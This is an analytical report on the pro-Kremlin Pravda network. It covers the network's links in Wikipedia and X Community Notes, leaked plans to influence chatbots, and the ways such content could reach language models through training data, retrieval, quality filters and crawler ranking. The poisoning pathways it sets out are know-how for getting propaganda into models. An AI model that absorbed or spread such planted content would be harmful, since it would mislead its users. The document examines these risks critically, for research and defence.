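# Pravda network citations in Wikipedia and X Community Notes, and their effect on chatbots

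## What is the Pravda network, and is it aimed at AI systems?

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported that Wikipedia contained more than 1,900 links to the network. They also reported that 153 Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts, mentioned the sites. They warned in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that such citations could carry Russian propaganda into large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text.

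How seriously to take that warning depends partly on what these sites are, and on whether their operators had chatbots in mind at all.

### How the sites work

The Pravda sites carry no reporting of their own. Software collects posts from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them by machine and publishes them on sites for particular countries and languages, plus a few for institutions and politicians, NATO and Emmanuel Macron among them. (*Pravda* is Russian for "truth"; the network has no connection with the newspaper of that name.)

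DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* lists TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT as the network's five largest sources in March 2026. The EU has sanctioned TASS's director general but not TASS itself. It has banned RIA Novosti, Lenta and RT from broadcasting, but a reader whose internet provider blocks RT's main site can still find RT's text, in translation, on a Pravda page. An earlier DFRLab analysis, *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, named a single Telegram channel, @Vbachir, as the primary source for most of the network's articles.

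For example, Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that normally covers entertainment, ran a short article claiming that Ukraine's president had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was catastrophic. On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites posted the claim, mostly in French and English but also in Romanian, Greek, Polish and several other languages. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported such a call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place.

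### Ownership and sanctions

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, a joint investigation with CheckFirst from February 2025, traces the Pravda network's model to Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer in Crimea who was building a local news aggregator as early as 2011. His agency, TigerWeb, launched crimea-news.com in 2013, and the earliest articles the investigators found there date from March 2014, when Russia took over the peninsula. Similar feeds followed for Russian and Ukrainian cities. Sites with "Pravda" in their names, meant for Ukrainian and Western readers, began to appear in 2022.

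In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the operation under the name Portal Kombat. The Pravda branch then had five domains, all for European audiences. The operators kept adding countries afterwards and moved nearly everything under one address, news-pravda.com. By early 2025 they were using 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions. The American edition appeared on 4 November 2024, a day before the presidential election.

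The evidence for TigerWeb's role is technical and fairly strong. Archived pages of crimea-news.com and a sister site for Sochi show the agency's logo. TigerWeb's website shared a Google advertising code with a group of similar news sites. The older regional sites and the newer Pravda sites fetch their articles through an identical internal interface. DFRLab also found that Shevchenko, according to his online résumé, worked in 2015 and 2016 for a state-owned company that built the web portal of Crimea's Russian-backed government. None of this shows who pays for the Pravda sites or what the client, if there is one, asked for.

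The EU sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb in July 2025 by amending the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), its legal act on Russia's "destabilising activities". The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said TigerWeb had spread pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, including France. This charge concerns propaganda in general rather than AI. The sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid EU citizens and companies from providing funds to those sanctioned, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU slaps new sanctions on Russia over hybrid threats, disinformation*. In April 2026, DFRLab found that the websites were still readily available to readers in the EU.

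### Size, and why the counts disagree

CheckFirst rebuilt its archive of the network in the autumn of 2026. According to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), as of 28 October the archive held 15,046,455 articles since June 2023, from 88 websites in 47 languages, with about 18,000 new articles a day over the preceding month. The English-language hub accounts for 2.4 million of them. The previous version of the archive held about 7 million articles, but part of the increase comes from older articles that the first collection had missed, so the network itself did not double in the meantime.

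Other reports give quite different numbers of sites. The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites behind 182 domains and subdomains in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The second figure is higher because old addresses stay live and redirect to new ones. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), but about 40 of those are Russian-language sites for Ukrainian cities and regions, which ASP treats as mostly separate. In April 2026, DFRLab reported more than 150 websites and more than eighty languages, nearly double the figures CheckFirst gave seven months later. Neither organisation explains the difference, which could easily come from counting redirects, language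 versions and inactive sites differently.

The widely repeated figure of more than 3.6 million articles a year is an extrapolation. ASP picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025, and found a mean of 213.4 articles per site. Across the whole network, that would be roughly 20,000 articles every two days, which gives the annual figure. ASP warned that this was probably too low because the American edition, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. NewsGuard then presented the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, a year that ASP had not measured.

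CheckFirst's archive holds 6.8 million articles from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3 million for June 2023 through December 2024. So ASP's estimate was indeed too low for 2025, and NewsGuard's version looks too high for 2024. The comparison is rough because ASP counts a post once for every site that copies it, while CheckFirst removed "potential duplicates" without defining them.

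### From a copied article to a chatbot

The worry about Wikipedia links is citation laundering, in which content from a discredited or sanctioned source gains credibility because a trusted page cites a copy of it. An outlet such as RIA Novosti publishes a claim, and a Pravda site republishes it in translation at an address that few people would connect with RIA Novosti. Someone then cites the copy in a Wikipedia article or a Community Note.

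The term describes an effect, so it can apply even when the person who adds the citation doesn't know where the text came from. The American Sunlight Project likewise distinguishes between intentional and unwitting "information laundering". Its example of the unwitting kind is the former US congressman Matt Gaetz, who in 2023 cited the Global Times, a Chinese propaganda outlet, while questioning a Pentagon official about American weapons in Ukraine.

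A claim on the web can reach a chatbot's answer through training data or through retrieval. Training data is the text a model learns from before its release, and developers take much of it from public web archives such as Common Crawl. Its influence is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and stays there even if a Wikipedia editor later deletes the Pravda link. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the live web while it answers and uses the pages it finds as sources, so a page's influence lasts only as long as the search keeps finding it. Retrieval is also much easier to observe from outside, because many chatbots list the pages they used, whereas an answer that draws on training data normally comes without a source. A Pravda link under a chatbot's answer is therefore good evidence of retrieval but almost no evidence of whether the model was trained on Pravda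 content.

### The argument that the audience is machines

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project published a report that named the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it. The group argued that the network's most likely intended audience is automated, citing the mismatch between what the sites publish and what human readers get from them.

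Very few people visit the sites. The American edition received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' front pages, half had eight subscribers or fewer, and the twelve X accounts that still worked averaged about 24 followers. The sites are also unpleasant to use, with no search function, scrolling that often fails and pictures that overlap the text. The Chinese text on the Taiwanese edition spells BRICS as "BRIKS", a leftover of the Russian spelling. RT, by contrast, runs polished sites, and Russian operators have spent heavily to win human audiences elsewhere. ASP also pointed to the network's creation date, which it puts at February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and to VIGINUM's finding that the sites use search engine optimisation (techniques for ranking higher in search results).

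ASP offers two other explanations besides its own. One is mass saturation, in which so many copies are online that people come across the material somewhere, and news sites and encyclopedias start to quote it. The other is the illusory truth effect, in which people more readily believe a claim they have seen several times, especially when the repetitions seem to come from different sources. ASP considers the three motives compatible. It lists Wikipedia citations under saturation, so the links found in March 2025 would be expected even if nobody at TigerWeb had ever thought about chatbots.

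ASP infers all of this from the network's design and cites no document or witness from inside TigerWeb. It cautiously writes that the network "may have been custom-built" for the purpose. Some of its supporting points are weaker than others. The timing is doubtful evidence because the network predates ChatGPT. A footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, and NewsGuard puts the launch in April 2022. TigerWeb had also been running news aggregators since the early 2010s, before anyone was writing propaganda for language models. Search optimisation attracts human readers as well as crawlers. Verbatim duplication only helps if developers leave the duplicates in their training data, and ASP acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether they do.

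The sites' poor usability may also have a more mundane explanation. A company that already owns the software can add another country at little cost, and it has little reason to fix the scrolling if its client never asks about readers. The mismatch between volume and audience is harder to explain. Publishing thousands of articles a day on sites with so few visitors makes little sense as direct persuasion, so the operators presumably expect the text to have its effect elsewhere. We can't tell from the design alone whether that means search results, other people's websites or language models.

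Eight days after ASP published its report, NewsGuard expressed far more certainty than ASP had, writing that it had "confirmed" a deliberate effort to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard's audit found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time, but an audit of answers cannot establish a motive. For evidence of motive, NewsGuard relied on ASP's report and a speech.

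### What other Russian operators have said and planned

The speaker was John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and who, according to NewsGuard, runs about 300 websites of his own. At a roundtable in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He wanted the material to come from diverse sources to influence future models. No one has stated the strategy more plainly in public. But Dougan also complained that existing models had learned from Western media and called for training models "from the Russian perspective", which sounds more like building new systems than seeding ChatGPT.

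Dougan does not speak for TigerWeb. NewsGuard connects him with the Pravda network because the Pravda sites republish stories he fabricated. His documented ties are to a different operation, Storm-1516, a Russian group that stages fake videos and news stories. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject describes him as a key contractor for the group in 2023 and 2024. It also connects him with a US Treasury finding that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, helped pay for an AI server and a network of 100 websites. Dougan has consistently denied government ties, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) notes.

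Documents that came to light in 2026 are better evidence of intent than speeches. They concern the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin influence campaigns. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) reported on the leak in May for Delfi Estonia and the investigative network OCCRP, in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. In June, Baker and Bengani (2026) described 73 files in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, for Bloomberg. The files included plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to capture search traffic and influence chatbots. Under a proposal for Armenia, operators would clone Wikipedia, track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there, including invented crimes by a leading politician.

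*Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, gives one of the files in English. In it, the agency reports having over 200,000 pages in its database for a German site and over 50,000 for an Armenian one. It sets the same monthly targets for each country: edit 100 articles, push 200 up the search rankings, and carry out 500 rounds of what it calls "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles. The file does not define "training". An outside firm cannot alter a commercial model's weights, so the term may mean feeding the articles to chatbots in conversation, or just getting the articles crawled.

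These figures come from the agency itself, and contractors in this trade have an incentive to impress their clients. The files are probably genuine, although most carry no logo and Laine and colleagues caution that many lack a clear author. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were authentic, and the two reporters used historical internet records to confirm that all 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January 2026, which the hosting company had recently suspended.

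By early 2026, at least one Kremlin contractor, the Social Design Agency, was setting itself targets for influencing chatbots, which makes it easier to believe that others had the same idea. But nothing in its planning papers that mention AI platforms concerns TigerWeb, and they date from almost a year after the March 2025 count. The agency also planned to build its own encyclopedias, while the links that DFRLab and CheckFirst counted were in the real Wikipedia, where any volunteer could have added them.

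## How often were Pravda sites cited, and who added the links?

The Wikipedia figures come from one study, which DFRLab and CheckFirst published on 12 March 2025. CheckFirst used Wikipedia's API, which lets software query the encyclopedia, to find pages that linked to the network's web addresses. It grouped the links by address and used an LLM to analyse what the pages were about. The search found 1,907 links to 162 sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages.

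### The links in Wikipedia

| Language edition | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 922 | 48% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30% |
| English | 133 | 7% |
| French | 28 | 1.5% |
| Bashkir | 28 | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 25 | 1.3% |
| Tatar | 25 | 1.3% |
| German | 19 | 1% |
| Polish | 17 | 0.9% |
| 35 other editions | 130 | 7% |

The Russian and Ukrainian editions together account for about 79 percent of the links, and the 35 editions in the last row average fewer than four each. Across all of Wikipedia, roughly one page in 33,000 had a Pravda link. That estimate uses the 2021 total of more than 55 million articles given in EUvsDisinfo's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* (2022), a study by the EEAS project that tracks Russian disinformation. The proportion is higher in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and presumably higher still among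 articles about the war.

The study is careless about the difference between links and articles. It introduces 922 and 580 as numbers of links, then refers to "922 entries" in Russian and "580 affected articles" in Ukrainian. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*, the company's own summary, also calls the 580 links articles. The table's figures can't be article counts, because those for the nine named editions add up to 1,777, more than the 1,672 pages found in all 44 languages. The error is small, since the average page had only 1.14 links, but it overstates the number of affected articles.

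Most of the links went to crimea-news.com, TigerWeb's early aggregator for Crimea. Many also went to the "topnews" and "uanews" sites, a later expansion aimed at Ukraine. In English, crimea-news.com was also common, along with newer addresses such as pravda-en.com and news-pravda.com. The headline figure therefore mostly counts links to old regional feeds in Russian and Ukrainian articles, while the worry about chatbots is mainly about the newer sites for foreign readers.

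DFRLab reports that editors added the links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but it gives no growth rate. Editors were also writing a lot about the war by then, so links to all kinds of news sites would have increased. A better measure would be Pravda links as a share of all new citations on the same subjects. The earliest surge DFRLab mentions was on Russian Wikipedia in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

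The largest theme is biographies, mainly of Russian and Ukrainian politicians and soldiers. Chronologies of the war and articles on military units and equipment come next. The Russian pages more often cover domestic biographies and regional politics, while the Ukrainian ones more often cover military operations and Russian losses. DFRLab puts "explicit invasion-related content" at 6.9 percent for Ukrainian Wikipedia and 3.9 percent for Russian. It does not explain what total these percentages are based on, or how often the LLM classified a page correctly.

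The Ukrainian pages are hard to reconcile with a Kremlin operation. They use words such as "invasion" and "losses", and many document Russian casualties, which Moscow does not publish. Someone compiling a list of casualties has good reason to read Russian local news, where deaths are more likely to appear. DFRLab itself has estimated Russian deaths from obituaries in local Telegram channels. The 28 links in Bashkir may have a similar explanation, since people who write about Bashkortostan would look for news from Russia anyway. DFRLab instead takes these links as a sign that the network is targeting Russia's domestic audience, and notes that Bashkortostan reportedly has the highest war deaths of any Russian region.

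The study doesn't report how many of the linked pages contained a false claim or which outlets the Pravda sites had copied them from, so we can't say how many of the 1,907 links are cases of citation laundering. A page on crimea-news.com about the result of a local election may be accurate and still be a poor source.

### Community Notes

X, then called Twitter, started Community Notes in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and opened it to the public in October 2022. Any user can volunteer, but contributors need a minimum "rating impact" score before they can write notes. A note appears under a post only if users with diverse viewpoints rate it similarly helpful, as *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) explains.

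CheckFirst found 153 Community Notes that mention Pravda addresses in X's public data, which DFRLab dates to between late 2023 and early 2025. Most mention a Pravda site to debunk it. About 110 give counterevidence, about 90 link to credible outside sources, about 70 call something fake or fabricated, and about 45 refer to Russian propaganda. Around ten include domain registration records to show that a site is Russian. It is therefore misleading to add the debunking notes to the Wikipedia links as further examples of the network gaining credibility.

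Some notes cite Pravda pages to support pro-Kremlin claims. DFRLab doesn't say how many, and subtracting 110 from 153 would not give the number. A note can identify a site as Russian without disputing its content, and a note on a true post can cite a Pravda article as "counterevidence". The 31 notes that mention yaroslavl-news.net, named after a Russian city, would be worth checking for such citations, but DFRLab doesn't discuss them separately.

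The smaller categories are approximate. The language figures add up to about 167 notes and the topic figures to about 163, but there were only 153 notes, so some must be counted more than once. CheckFirst's figure of 57 percent in English seems to come from dividing the 95 English notes by 167. Dividing by 153 gives 62 percent.

About 25 of the notes concern a single hoax. In February 2025 the Pravda network promoted a false story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood celebrities, including Angelina Jolie, Ben Stiller and Jean-Claude Van Damme. The story relied on fabricated videos in the style of E! News, an American entertainment programme. Note writers pointed out that the videos did not appear on E! News's channels and that Van Damme's name was misspelled. They also cited Stiller's denial and fact-checks by the news agency AFP, and traced Pravda domains to Russia. A large share of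 the notes therefore reflects how quickly users reacted to one story, and is a poor measure of how often they come across the network in an ordinary month.

CheckFirst concludes that Community Notes could annotate only a small fraction of the network's content on X. It compares the 153 notes, written "over the course of 3 years", with 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com that its monitoring tool collected in "just 3 months". Both periods are shorter according to the dates in the study. The notes span about a year and a half, and the posts run from January to 7 March 2025, just over two months. The notes also cover the whole network, while the posts cover only news-pravda.com, which about 67 of the notes mention.

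Even with matching dates, the comparison would not show how many of the misleading posts had notes. The 153 notes exclude any that debunk a Pravda story without linking to the Pravda site, and may include some attached to posts that don't link to it. The direct test would be to remove the posts that were not misleading from the 2,018 and count how many of the rest had notes. CheckFirst may well be right that few did, especially since its sample of posts was incomplete, but these figures don't establish it.

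DFRLab and CheckFirst also do not say how many of the 153 notes passed the helpfulness test and appeared under a post. Ordinary readers may never have seen some of them, whether the notes debunked a Pravda site or relied on one.

### Who added the Wikipedia links?

The March 2025 study repeatedly implies that someone planned the Wikipedia citations. It says the chronologies suggest Pravda sources were "strategically utilized", and that biographical material recurring across languages indicates "coordinated content dissemination". It also calls monthly peaks "strategic increases". These patterns have ordinary explanations. Volunteers often translate an article from one Wikipedia edition into another and keep its references, which would put the same biography and the same Pravda link in several languages. Chronologies of a war that began in 2022 would also have many entries from 2022 onwards.

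Later versions of the claim were stronger. Valentin Châtelet, one of the study's two authors, wrote in *Exposing Pravda* (2025) that Russian narratives posing as authoritative sources on Wikipedia "are rewriting the story of Russia's war in Ukraine". His article adds no new evidence about Wikipedia. The day before, The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (2025) reported that the Russian operation got links edited into Wikipedia and public Facebook groups, "probably with the help of human contractors". The newspaper gives no source for the claim about contractors.

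None of these publications analyses who added the links, although every Wikipedia article has a public revision history that shows when each link appeared and which account added it. If a few new accounts had added hundreds of links, or had replaced good references with newly published Pravda pages, that would be strong evidence of an operation. Hundreds of established editors adding one or two links each would suggest carelessness. CheckFirst has published its data on GitHub, so other researchers could do this analysis without repeating the search.

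EUvsDisinfo had already tracked Wikipedia citations of four other pro-Kremlin outlets: SouthFront, NewsFront, InfoRos and the Strategic Culture Foundation. All four have links to Russian intelligence services and are under US sanctions for trying to interfere in the 2020 election. In 2021 the researchers used Wikipedia's own search, other search engines and databases of web links to look for articles that cited these outlets. They then processed tens of thousands of revisions to find out when editors had added or removed the references.

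By late 2021, at least 625 articles cited one of the four outlets. Russian Wikipedia had the most, with 136, followed by Arabic with 70 and Spanish with 52. Many of these articles concerned the wars in the Middle East, particularly Syria. The researchers found nothing suspicious in the timing of the additions or the main contributors' other activity, and concluded that there were "no grounds to believe" that the references resulted from malicious manipulation.

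In one example, the English Wikipedia article on Iran, which had more than 11,000 views a day, cited the Strategic Culture Foundation's site for a press release by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes Russia and China. The site had only republished the text, and the reference supported what the article said. EUvsDisinfo still considered such links harmful because they make the outlet look more respectable to the next editor, who may cite something false from it.

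The pilot is the best available evidence on how this kind of link gets into Wikipedia, but it predates the full-scale invasion and did not examine Pravda sites. Skilled operators could also have spread their edits over many accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, saw signs of this in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), which examined accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and that Wikipedia later blocked. The accounts seemed to divide edits on similar pages among themselves to avoid detection. Because the sample included only blocked accounts, it is weak evidence of who adds most links to Russian sources.

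Based on interviews with experienced editors, *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) suggests that the Russian government may not have tried to manipulate English Wikipedia in 2022 and 2023, perhaps because it prioritized platforms such as Telegram and TikTok. One editor did describe paid editing between 2014 and 2016. The study also found that poor sources could arrive without any plan, because newer accounts, unable to edit the restricted war articles directly, requested changes on the discussion pages and often offered links to Russian state media. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) summarizes the interviews as showing no evidence of a state-sponsored operation, although editors reported disruptive accounts on both the Russian and the Ukrainian side.

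Political manipulation of Wikipedia doesn't always involve links. In a more recent article, EUvsDisinfo says that editors have repeatedly changed the page on Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to reflect Russian-aligned views of history. The page was at times locked while it contained the disputed wording, which prevented corrections. A search for Pravda addresses would miss such edits.

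### Professional writers cite the network too

People who have no reason to help Russia often link to Pravda sites. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 websites outside the network that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81 percent of those pages, the writer treated the article as credible and didn't mention its origins or bias. Another 11 percent mentioned the Russian connection but not the influence operation, and 3 percent explained the operation properly. On the remaining 5 percent, the link was in a peripheral part of the page, such as a comment section.

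The first group included The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, and the second included The Washington Post, Newsweek and Fortune. Only about 5 percent of the 303 sites belonged to the Russian state or to Russian influence operations. More than three quarters, from political magazines to personal blogs, published mainly commentary, and nearly 20 percent were news outlets, fact-checkers, universities or non-profits.

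Journalists with editors and fact-checkers make this mistake, so Wikipedia volunteers can easily make it too. A Pravda page looks like an ordinary news report, and it may be the first English or Ukrainian version of a Russian item that a search turns up. ISD found that about 40 percent of the linking pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in their headlines, as one would expect if writers found the Pravda articles while researching those subjects. ISD's figures show that unwitting citation is common enough to explain many of the Wikipedia links, though they don't identify who added them.

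Like the Wikipedia study, ISD did not record whether the cited articles were false, so "treated as credible" includes links to accurate but badly sourced news. The roughly 245 pages that treated the network as credible gained more than 22,000 shares and other reactions on social media, against roughly 9,500 for the approximately nine pages that explained what it was. ISD calls the second group less popular, but the average page in that group received more than ten times as many shares and reactions. With so few pages, a single widely shared article could account for that difference.

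### What Wikipedia can do about it

Wikipedia's editors have two main tools against bad sources. The milder one is deprecation, which Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes as a formal statement that a source is unreliable in nearly all circumstances. An editor proposes it, and it takes effect if a public debate among editors ends in consensus. A bot then usually removes links added by unregistered users and by accounts less than seven days old. More established editors see a warning, which they can dismiss. The Daily Mail was the first source to be deprecated, in 2017, and the pro-Kremlin outlets ANNA News and EADaily followed in 2022 and 2023.

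Deprecation doesn't delete existing links, and Wikipedia tells editors to judge those case by case. Editors can also remove a bad citation without deprecating the site, because the ordinary rules on reliable sources already allow that. The spam blacklist is a stronger tool, which prevents anyone from saving an edit that contains a link to a listed site. English Wikipedia has its own blacklist, and another covers all Wikimedia projects. Editors usually reserve blacklisting for spam and other persistent abuse, so evidence about who added the Pravda links would also matter for that decision.

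Deprecation has worked on English Wikipedia before. In December 2019, a single editor's proposal led it to deprecate SouthFront and NewsFront, and EUvsDisinfo found that experienced editors then removed most references to the sanctioned outlets. But decisions on English Wikipedia don't bind the other editions, and hundreds of articles in other languages still cited the same outlets two years later. This seriously limits what deprecation on English Wikipedia could do about the Pravda network, since 93 percent of the links found in March 2025 were outside that edition.

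CheckFirst called on the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, to make sure its platform does not spread disinformation. ISD later released a free extension for Chrome and Edge that warns users when they open a Pravda site, which could alert editors before they add a link to it.

There seems to be no public account of what Wikipedia's editors did about the links after March 2025, and no newer count. DFRLab covered the network again in April 2026 but didn't update the figures for Wikipedia or Community Notes. It is therefore unclear how many of the 1,907 links editors have removed.

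## How could a citation reach a language model?

A Pravda citation on Wikipedia could affect a language model in several ways. The sentence it supports could enter training data, or a chatbot could find that sentence while searching the web. The link itself could make the cited page look like good training text, or help a web crawler find it. Community Notes could also reach a model, because X publishes them as data. Researchers have documented parts of these routes, but no published study seems to have followed a Pravda claim from a citation to a chatbot's answer.

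### The Wikipedia sentence as training data

Developers train models on Wikipedia. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for Meta's first Llama models, which included copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022 in 20 languages, among them Russian and Ukrainian, the two editions with most of the Pravda links. Wikipedia made up 4.5 percent of the training mix, but the larger models were trained on it about 2.45 times, compared with 1.1 times for the main web data. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore had roughly twice the weight of one on an ordinary web page.

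References are usually lost when Wikipedia articles are turned into training data. Touvron and colleagues removed hyperlinks from the text. The cleaned Wikipedia dataset described on TensorFlow's *wikipedia* page leaves out "unwanted sections (references, etc.)". *FineWiki*, made from August 2025 copies of Wikipedia in 325 languages, excludes most reference sections, and the pipeline behind *wikipedia-markdown*, another training set, removes citations. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, most people who build training datasets lose the references when they flatten Wikipedia articles into plain text.

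This keeps the Pravda address out of the training data but leaves the claim in, without a source. A developer who searches the dataset for Pravda domains will not find the claim.

In an invented example, a Telegram channel claims that a Ukrainian brigade lost 400 soldiers in one night, and a Pravda site publishes the post in English. A Wikipedia volunteer adds the figure to a chronology of the war and cites the Pravda page. In August, a developer downloads Wikipedia as training data and strips out the references, which leaves the claim without its source. In September, another volunteer notices the source and deletes the sentence from Wikipedia, but the developer's copy still contains it.

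The finished model might still never repeat the figure. It would have been trained on that sentence only two or three times among more than a trillion words or parts of words, and other accounts of the battle might contradict it. We know that Wikipedia's prose enters training data without its references. False Pravda claims have plausibly entered this way, but we can't be sure because nobody has reported how many of the sentences with Pravda references were false.

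### Retrieval from Wikipedia or from the Pravda site

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the brigade's losses in August, while the sentence is still on Wikipedia. The chatbot searches the web, finds the chronology and gives the figure of 400, citing Wikipedia. The user would have to open the article and check the footnote to find the Pravda page. If the search also turns up the Pravda page, the chatbot may cite both, and a single Telegram post will look like two independent sources.

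Deleting the sentence works much better here than it does for training data. The chatbot loses its Wikipedia source once the search provider updates its copy of the article, and developers who use Wikimedia Enterprise's live service can get the latest revision immediately. The Pravda page stays online, but DFRLab's April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, points out that a chatbot's operator can exclude the whole domain from search results. Blocking the domain would not have helped in August because the chatbot could still have found the claim on Wikipedia.

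Chatbots retrieve Pravda pages directly. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst got ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to display material from news-pravda.com. An analyst at InfoEpi Lab reported that ChatGPT had cited the site in reply to a question about a transgender statistic, which had no obvious connection with Russia. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) reports that Wikipedia is among the domains language models cite most often. But none of this shows a chatbot repeating a Pravda claim that it found on Wikipedia, which is the case that matters for citation laundering.

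### Community Notes as data

Anyone can download X's Community Notes, and AI researchers already use them. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned notes from 2025 into 15,992 claims in five languages, each labelled true or false, to test how well models detect misinformation. They kept the web addresses the note writers had cited.

The dataset uses only notes that raters had found helpful, which would exclude many notes that cite a Pravda site in support of a Kremlin claim. Notes that debunk a Pravda article could be more of a problem. The dataset lists a note's links as leads to evidence, and the published method describes no step that separates sources the writer trusted from sites the writer was exposing. A note warning readers about a Pravda article could therefore add that article's address to a list of suggested sources. Nobody has reported this happening with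 a Pravda link, but the public data would make it easy to check.

So far, the sources cited by models that search the web only partly match those cited by note writers. Singh and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's sources and the domains cited in the notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-4.3 scored 0.62, GPT-5-nano 0.13 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.04. Grok's score may be higher partly because it cited about 22 pages per claim, while GPT-5-nano cited about one.

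When the researchers gave the models the notes' links, Grok's overlap rose to 0.94 and GPT-5-nano's to 0.56, and both classified claims slightly more accurately. Gemini kept using other sources and didn't improve. The researchers suggest training a tool on Community Notes to recommend sources for new claims. This would give note writers more direct influence on what chatbots read, and anyone building the tool would need to remove links that writers had cited only as examples of propaganda.

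### The link as a sign of quality

Developers filter web archives heavily, because much of the web is spam, menus and repeated text. For the first Llama models, Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from pages picked at random. They then discarded every page it did not classify as cited by Wikipedia. The filter covered English pages from Common Crawl, which made up 67 percent of the training mix.

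A Pravda page cited on Wikipedia could become an example of good text for the classifier, but English Wikipedia had only 133 Pravda links in March 2025, far too few to have much effect on a classifier that learns from a very large number of cited pages. To pass the filter, even a cited page has to resemble the kind of text that Wikipedia cites, and a translated news report may do so whether or not anyone has cited it. The newer Pravda sites could not have reached the first Llama models this way, because the filtered pages came from 2017 to 2020.

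Some later developers kept the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a classifier that recognises whether a text "would be referenced by Wikipedia", alongside others trained on Llama 2's judgments of quality. *RedPajama* (2024), an open dataset, uses websites cited by Wikipedia as one of four kinds of good English text, but for other languages it uses only Wikipedia itself. It keeps all the pages and attaches the scores to them, so its users decide what to discard.

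Other pipelines select for different qualities. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tried several kinds of text as examples of good quality, including Wikipedia articles and popular answers from an online forum. *GneissWeb* (2025) relies on examples of instructions and answers, highly rated posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, pages that an LLM rated as educational, and synthetic text. A Wikipedia citation gives a page no advantage in such a filter. The leading AI companies don't publish enough about their current filters to show which approach they use.

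### The link as a path for crawlers

Common Crawl can't archive the whole web, so it ranks domains to decide which to visit more often. Its main measure is harmonic centrality, which is based on how many links separate a domain from every other domain. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. Burns, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, writes that a single link from a well-connected site may raise the score more than dozens of links from isolated ones. Wikipedia is one of the best-connected sites on the web, so a link from it ought to raise a domain's score more than most links do.

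However, Wikipedia marks its external links "nofollow", a tag used to ask search engines not to treat links as endorsements. Google (2019) changed the tag from a rule to a "hint", but said it would still generally not consider such links for ranking. Ranking matters for retrieval too, because preliminary figures reported by Burns suggest that chatbots are more likely to cite pages that rank highly in Google.

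Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that its crawler also honours nofollow, so it should not discover a Pravda page through a Wikipedia footnote. It is less clear whether the footnote can still raise the Pravda site's rank. Common Crawl (2017) said that its first map of links between websites included all types of links, and it mentioned no exception for nofollow. If that still holds, a Wikipedia citation could make the crawler visit a Pravda site more often without leading it to a particular page. Links from the magazines and blogs that ISD studied could do the same.

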